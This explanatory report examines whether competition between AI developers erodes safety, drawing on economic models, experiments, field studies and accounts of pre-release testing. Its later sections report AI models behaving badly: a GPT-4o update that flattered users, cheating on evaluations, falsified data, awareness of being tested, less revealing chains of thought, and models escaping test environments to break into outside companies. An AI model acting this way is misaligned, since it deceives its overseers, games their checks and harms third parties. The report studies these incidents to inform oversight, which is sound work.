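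Open-weight releases are far from this ideal. A company that publishes a model's weights may keep its training methods secret, and it usually has sole access to the model for months before release. Either advantage restores part of the reward for being ahead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings, and models only catastrophes from loss of control, not the risk that criminals misuse downloaded models.

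### Assumed numbers

Gan takes the figures of 18 months, 75 percent and three companies from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, and calls them illustrative. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle at which developers race at the same speed falls to 1.7 percent a month, and removing the prize first closes 69 percent of the gap instead of 91 percent.

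The prize's large role in the main case partly results from how Gan fits the model. Gan assumes that racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, then picks the value of κ that makes this the equilibrium. The prize therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the neglected hazard can't explain. The model can show that those two causes are too weak to produce such a fast race on their own, but not that developers race that fast or that the prize is the reason. In some cases no value of κ produces this equilibrium, such as when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent.

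The model also omits customer revenue. Its developers lose no sales when they take computing power away from customers or launch late, so it understates the cost of both research and delay. Suppose a month's delay cost each developer 1 percent of its total value in lost sales. The hurdle for three developers would rise by three percentage points, to about 11.3 percent. If Gan then refitted the model to the same speed, the prize would have to account for only 4.5 points of the hurdle instead of 7.5, and ordinary sales would account for the rest.

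The benchmark is the common rule that maximises the developers' joint profit, so it also leaves out the losses of a catastrophe's victims and the gains to customers from getting better models sooner. The best speed for society could therefore be slower or faster than the benchmark.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

In Gan's model, developers choose one research share for the whole race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at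 a smaller rate β with its rival's.

"Pacing" in this model means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*. Whether the firms will do so depends on the effective hazard, the constant level of risk that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing risk does. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
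- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. If both firms race, their profit growth rate is higher than if both pace by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace, so they have no reason to cooperate and a promise to pace would not last.

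When the hazard is above 1.0, the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. Dropping from racing to pacing reduces its profit growth by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, but avoids a larger loss from the hazard. The leader can reduce the danger alone because the danger depends on the more capable firm, so by staying at the threshold, it keeps both firms safe until its rival catches up.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader expects its rival to race forever, slowing down brings only a short period of safety, and the leader loses its lead. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for continuing to race, so the leader races. If both firms expect pacing, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety,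 and both are better off. When the leader expects its rival to race, racing is worth only about 1.5 percent more than slowing down, so a modest penalty for racing might change its choice.

The hazard in these comparisons includes only the firms' own lost profits, so a risk too low to restrain two companies could still be far too high for everyone else. Restraint also becomes harder once capabilities are far above the threshold, because safety takes a long time to catch up and the firms remain in danger throughout. The leader then keeps racing even if its rival would be willing to hold back.

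Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the value of information. In one version of their model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys a model. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for the length of the lag. With *g* = 0.5 and a lag of six months, it builds a lead equal to three months of racing before the other firm can respond. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

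The two results differ because the players can use the information differently. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close their rivals are and then choose once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by racing, so the knowledge discourages the breach. Companies that compete for years are closer to the second situation. Real developers can also have hidden progress, since OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished when Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by tracking models before deployment.

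### Splitting resources between speed and safety

A developer with a limited research budget may have to take money and chips from safety to move faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off among firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond the human level. In the model, when a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, total spending on speed rises and total spending on safety falls. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

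In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own computing power, so the two papers describe different changes to a market. Gan's case is closer to a start-up that raises new money and buys its own chips, while the case of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to a company that splits in two.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the university's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so once others are racing it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds the whole industry would free each firm from having to keep up. Other explanations are possible,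 such as that executives expect regulation to hurt their smaller rivals more.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are only a few firms, they may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise it. This partly supports the argument that profits pay for safety work, but only in a concentrated market. It also points to a drawback of proposals to restrict computing power, which could leave a small group of developers with less to spend on safety. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

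Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by one firm. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The researchers also find that a cautious government-backed project can improve the outcome. Both results depend on a believable commitment, because rivals have little reason to slow down for a company that could quietly return to full speed.

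### Competition that rewards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies much more ordinary harms. Suppose several travel agencies build customer-service chatbots on one provider's model. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency damages its reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider's training improves every agency's chatbot, while an agency's training improves only that agency's chatbot.

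An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Part of its gain is a loss to those rivals. Tsoy finds that competition therefore makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In Gan's model, developers trying to take business from one another also spend more than would maximise their joint profit, but on speed rather than safety.

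Tsoy's formulas allow a rough calculation. Let *m* be the number of agencies and γ the similarity of their products, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, and the agencies do at least some of it themselves, the training behind each chatbot exceeds the level that maximises industry profit by a factor of

√[(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)]

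With γ = 0.5, that is 15 percent too much for two agencies and 63 percent too much for six. But with six agencies, each earns less, and by the same formulas each chatbot has 21 percent less training behind it than with two. So competition can produce too much safety by the industry's standard and still leave each product less safe than it would be with fewer rivals.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because its safety training benefits all the agencies, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit. If the provider captures half of the gains from each deal under a subscription contract, and the value of its data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount, it buys about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate negotiations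 don't produce such an agreement. Under some conditions, the provider can instead spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit.

Frontier developers are the providers in this mathematical model. Tsoy's encouraging result applies to the companies that build on their AI models, so it is little reassurance about the tests developers run before release.

Tsoy argues that competition among several providers would change fees but not the amount of safety training, as long as switching providers is difficult. The model leaves out the timing of releases, so it doesn't account for the pressure to launch first. Making the provider liable for accidents wouldn't necessarily increase safety training either. If the law only moves part of the agencies' liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and safety training doesn't change. New liability increases safety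 training if more training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it can reduce training by making the product less profitable.

### Why the models disagree

The models give different answers because their firms compete in different ways and suffer from different harms.

| Model | How a firm gets ahead of its rivals | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | It takes fewer precautions | Every team |
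| Gan | It finishes earlier | Every developer |
| Fudenberg and Koh | It builds more capable models | Both firms |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | It moves resources from safety to speed | Every firm, whether or not it races |
| Tsoy | It has fewer accidents | The firm whose product fails |

Competition improves safety in Tsoy's model because each firm pays for its own accidents and safety training doesn't delay its product. If accidents harmed third parties who could not make the firm pay, a safer product would give the firm no cost advantage. If safety training delayed the launch, the firm would have to weigh fewer accidents against lost sales. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks, which are the only risks in Gan's model.

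Tsoy's agencies and Gan's developers both compete harder for business as rivals are added. The disagreement between the models has less to do with the number of firms than with whether they compete by offering safer products or faster ones. A frontier developer has reasons to do both, since its customers care about faults that affect them but much less about dangers to other people.

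## Experiments and field studies on competition and care

Mathematical models can only show what a calculating competitor would do in a race. Evidence of what people actually do comes from an experiment designed to resemble an AI race, and from other fields where economists can measure both rivalry and quality. In several of these studies, people with more to lose to a rival took less care, though the effect ranges from barely detectable to large.

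### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other for "technological supremacy". Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race ended with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Each round also paid a few points, always more for an unsafe move than for a safe one.

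Unsafe moves exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was

*p* × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

where the maximum risk *p* was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept their points from the individual rounds.

The rules make unsafe moves very tempting. In a nine-round race, a player can expect these points:

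| Player's moves | Rival's moves | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | All safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| All safe | All unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All unsafe | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Even at the highest risk level, one unsafe move against a cautious rival raises a player's expected points from 59 to 99, because half a step is enough to win and the chance of a setback is only 10 percent. But if both players keep trying to get ahead, they can end up with 7 points each.

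Participants chose the unsafe move 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels, and found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The gap between the lowest level and the others was about a third of a standard deviation. However, they added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. The gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. A separate gambling task meant to measure participants' appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe moves.

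### Responding to the rival and falling behind

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. In the clearest pattern, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. At those odds, a player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move 45 percent of the time would choose it 66 percent of the time. The link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), in a model that accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game.

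The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just moved safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Players who had just moved unsafely showed no such pattern. In simpler analyses, which average over these situations, players who were behind were no more likely to move unsafely than players who were ahead.

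The rules may also explain some of the risk-taking by players who were behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up lost nothing by moving unsafely. This differs from the AI market, where a company in last place can still release a model that does damage.

All the results about opponents and race position are exploratory, and they are associations rather than measured effects of one move on the next. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more carefully people would have played without one.

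*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5's share was 33 percent, and humans' was 56 percent. Changing the prompt to describe the player as more willing to take risks raised the share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time in a comprehension test but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. The choices may therefore depend more on the model and the prompt's wording than on any understanding of the race, and they are poor evidence of what AI companies would do.

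### Laboratories racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive records when each team collected its data and submitted its finished structure, along with objective measures of quality, such as how fine the detail in the data is.

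Hill and Stein counted a protein as contested if a second team had already submitted the same or a very similar structure when the first team's became public. About 8 percent of the 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories were contested. This measures pressure imperfectly, because scientists may hurry to beat a rival who doesn't exist. So for their main comparison, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein's structure, using facts known in advance, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations.

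The important proteins were over 60 percent more likely to be contested. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. These are differences between important and unimportant proteins rather than contested and uncontested ones, so the quality might be lower because important proteins are harder to solve. But adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

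The best check comes from structural genomics groups, whose task is to solve a wide variety of proteins and who care less about being first. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. Hill and Stein's estimates imply these differences between important and unimportant proteins:

| | Structural genomics groups | Other laboratories |
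|---|---|---|
| Time spent | about 2 months longer | about 2½ months shorter |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower |

If the smaller decline in quality at structural genomics groups reflects how hard the proteins are, competition accounts for the remaining 0.39 standard deviations, or 60 percent, of the decline at ordinary laboratories. The structural genomics groups also worked much faster overall, partly because they often skipped writing a paper, so fast work isn't necessarily careless.

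Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in several fields, asking them to imagine a project with a randomly assigned level of competition. Those who imagined more competition planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality in the structures, usually by repeating the whole experiment at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein put the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Releasing a better AI model, however, doesn't undo the harm an earlier one has already done.

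### Garages that test their customers' cars

In New York, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. The state sets the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, and they want to keep drivers' valuable repair business. Passing a car that exceeds the limits pleases the driver but harms the people who breathe the exhaust. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

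*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The average pass rate was 93 percent. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so roughly one more car passed for every hundred that would have failed.

The effect is small, but several patterns point to cheating. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Mechanics can fake a pass by erasing a car's stored fault codes. This is easier with cars built before 2001, because the rules allow those cars more incomplete self-checks. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of these older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Garages in their first year of testing responded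 to each competitor about four times as strongly as established garages.

The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, compared the results of more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles from before and after a new company entered. The pass rate for emissions tests at existing stations rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so they failed about half as many cars. The rise began at least two quarters before the new company opened, perhaps because stations wanted a reputation for easy tests by the time drivers had a choice.

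Most of this change came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where nearly every garage already had competitors nearby. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several testing companies, they found almost no effect, despite other evidence of cheating there. Comparing crowded markets with slightly more crowded ones can therefore miss most of the damage from competition.

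Local air pollution rose by about 20 percent after a new company entered. Chile mostly let new companies into areas where the number of vehicles was growing, which might account for some of that increase.

### Competition that improved quality

Competition has improved quality in other industries. Bennett and colleagues cite Matsa (2011), which found that supermarkets facing more competition kept their shelves better stocked. The spread of Walmart was a good test because it exposed existing chains to a strong competitor they hadn't chosen. It reduced shortages at large chains by about a third. A shopper notices an empty shelf at once, bears the inconvenience personally and can shop elsewhere next time.

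Even this result doesn't hold everywhere. Bennett and colleagues also cite studies in which other retailers and factories facing more competition held less stock.

### What carries over to AI developers

The studies suggest that competition protects buyers better than other people. Chile's inspections cover both emissions and mechanical safety, and competition raised the pass rate for both. Pollution increased, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on accidents. They suggest that drivers still learn about dangerous faults and, because they are at risk themselves, repair them or drive more carefully. AI customers likewise have more reason to care about faults that hurt them than about misuse that hurts strangers, and some may prefer weaker safeguards, just as drivers prefer a lenient garage.

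Buyers also must be able to see quality before competition can reward it. An AI customer can compare price, speed and benchmark scores on launch day, but can't easily tell whether a developer spent two weeks or ten looking for dangerous behaviour. Publishing more safety results might help, but the protein laboratories rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their structures. Being first still brought most of the credit. AI developers face a similar problem if customers read a poor safety report and buy the model anyway.

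Inspectors reduce cheating only if they can detect it and don't depend on the firms they inspect. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109, but garages still cheated. Frontier developers do much of their own safety testing, so they are more like carmakers than garages. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect when a test was under way and change how the car behaved. AI models can also detect tests and change their behaviour, without anyone designing them to, so even an honest developer can get misleading results.

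If AI developers could choose their outside evaluators and drop the strict ones, evaluators would have the same incentive to be lenient as garages that test vehicles. Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area a single testing company, or assigning each driver to a station. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that assigns evaluators to developers.

We can't estimate from these studies how many weeks of testing an AI developer skips because of competition. But if the AI market resembles Chile's inspection market, developers became less careful mostly when the first serious rivals appeared, and adding or removing one developer now would make little difference.

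## Safety testing before releases at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's testers reportedly had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. These figures can't be compared directly to show a trend, because the first covers a whole testing effort and the second a single outside group. Most of the public evidence is hard to compare for the same reason. It comes from company statements, testers' own accounts and press reports based on unnamed sources, few of which measure the same thing.

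| Model and release | Time for testing | Who had access | Kind of evidence | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Staff and outside testers | Press report | On release |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for some tests | OpenAI's safety staff | Press report | August 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Almost a week of extra biological tests | Staff and a biosecurity consultancy | Press report | On release |
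| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | | | Company document | About three weeks later |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers | Staff and outside testers | Press report | On release |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | | | Company document | Six weeks later |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks for one outside group | METR | Tester's account | On release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days for one outside group | Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and others | Company statement | On release, revised later |

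### The reports of shrinking tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date that its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it wanted to pre-empt Google, though this evidence is only circumstantial.

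In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's new models, including o3, had only days to do it. Its sources were eight staff members and outside testers, who would normally have expected several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months testers had for GPT-4 and links the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. The testers knew firsthand how little time they had, but they were less well placed to know why.

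OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. That framework also allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Automation could plausibly speed up checks that testers already know how to run, but it is less likely to help with dangers nobody has thought of yet. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into testing.

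Four months later, the nonprofit evaluator METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. This doesn't refute the earlier report, since METR and the newspaper's unnamed sources may have had different arrangements, but it is some evidence that testing time hasn't consistently fallen.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for personal advice.

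OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a faulty model got through the company's checks. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring the answers they write and making high-scoring answers more likely. For the faulty model, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

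The update then generally did well on standard tests, which used fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

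Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model had reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later described as the wrong call.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. That night OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full reversal took about 24 hours. OpenAI also changed its process:

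- It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to experts' hands-on testing.
- For some updates it would first let volunteers try the model and give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

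Another month of the same tests would probably not have caught the fault, because none of them checked for it. So the episode is weak evidence that a hurried schedule causes unsafe releases. OpenAI said it went ahead because users liked the product, and did not cite a rival's launch. Competition may still have mattered indirectly. The New York garages passed polluting cars to please their customers, and an AI company competing for users similarly has good reason to trust a measure of how much they like its product.

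### Late system cards and a late alarm

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's version of a system card, about three weeks later. It had labelled the first release experimental and said documentation would follow. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a card on 20 August. OpenAI had taken nearly three months to publish a card for GPT-4o.

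When a model card is published late, people use the model before outsiders can check what the developer found, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. Postponing the card is the easiest way to save time before a launch, because the developer can start selling the model without it.

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when senior safety staff told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help people create biological weapons. Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and competitors were rushing out models. Its testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, so they worked from a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

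The testers offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

This is a rare case of an executive describing commercial pressure on a particular safety test, and the company extended the test. But much of the story comes from Amodei, whose company had advertised "AI that you can trust" on billboards. The delay was also short, and the result was the one Anthropic needed. A finding that required months of new safeguards would have tested its willingness to wait much more. The schedule was also so tight that a serious concern about weapons could emerge days before launch.

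### Testing in 2026

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model's launch day, 3 September. The card lists the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the outside testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's biological capabilities, and Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking capabilities. Four private red-teaming firms tried to get past the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

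Astra appeared much better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests. In one test, the models attempted extremely hard hacking exercises, and OpenAI planted a shortcut in nearby systems that the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked those systems in 55 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute found behavior that OpenAI's honeypot had missed. The institute simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project and using fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often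 considered that the situation might be simulated, so it is unknown how it would have behaved on the real internet.

In three days of automated testing, high-speed access let Apollo collect far more evidence than a person could have gathered by hand. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16 percent chance of seeing even one case (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰). But in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at the highest, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is.

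OpenAI also reported that one safety problem had got worse. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The company also began monitoring how Astra used tools for customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as having a "significant compute cost", which suggests that OpenAI does not drop every precaution that cuts into its margins.

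A card published on time can still be incomplete. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the alignment tests' limits and removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about their graders. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had run them with the wrong settings.

Outside testers can also depend on the developer for permission to publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and it says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

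METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that its estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating, a problem that more time with the same tasks would not have solved. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust and relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

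OpenAI lists many outside testers, but outside testing varies across the industry. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, carried out with Anthropic and dated 22 September 2026. It lists no evaluations of Gemini or Grok models, although other organisations may have tested those. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, covers safeguards, honesty, sabotage and awareness of being tested, and includes a section on how the company decided to release the model.

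The drawback of giving outside testers earlier access is that the model is still changing. The version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that the UK AI Security Institute first examined differed substantially in ability from the final one, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. To give testers more time with the finished model, a developer would have to delay its release.

### Models used inside the companies

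Developers use their models internally well before releasing them to the public, sometimes with fewer protections. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test. Claude models also broke into three companies during Anthropic's own testing, while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

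Developers have a legitimate reason to switch off safeguards when testing how well a model can hack, because they can't measure this if the model refuses to try. But testers then have to contain the model in another way, and in these cases the containment failed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

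Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models used inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. He suggested that this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but didn't name one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people's knowledge.

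OpenAI tightened its internal rules before launching Astra. Models of this class must now pass alignment tests before employees can use them, and access is restricted at first. OpenAI monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and the monitoring system can alert staff who are able to stop the work. These controls didn't end escapes across the company. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another one in late September and paused training for the second time in three months.

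These risks begin months before any launch, so a rival's launch date has little direct effect on them. Competition could still add to them, because a developer that uses a new model in its own research sooner may build the next one sooner, and neither customers nor competitors can easily see which precautions it skipped. Longer tests before public release wouldn't change that incentive. METR also notes, in discussing Sol, that tests of a finished model can't establish whether the model merely learned during training to evade the developer's monitoring. Checking that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

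### Whether competition shortened the tests

The best evidence would be a document or a witness saying that a company cut a particular test because of a rival's launch. None of OpenAI's statements on the GPT-4o update or Astra says this. The press reports on GPT-4o and o3 come closest, because they describe both a fixed launch date and testers who felt rushed. Competition probably contributed in both cases, but the dates could also have been set simply because the company was impatient to sell a finished product, as a company without competitors might be.

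Two releases in September 2026 allow a rough check on whether competition shortens safety testing. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of the month and Astra followed days later. Even if Fable 5.1 made OpenAI rush, it could have shortened Astra's tests by a few days at most. By then, despite giving rivals plenty of chances to take its customers, OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

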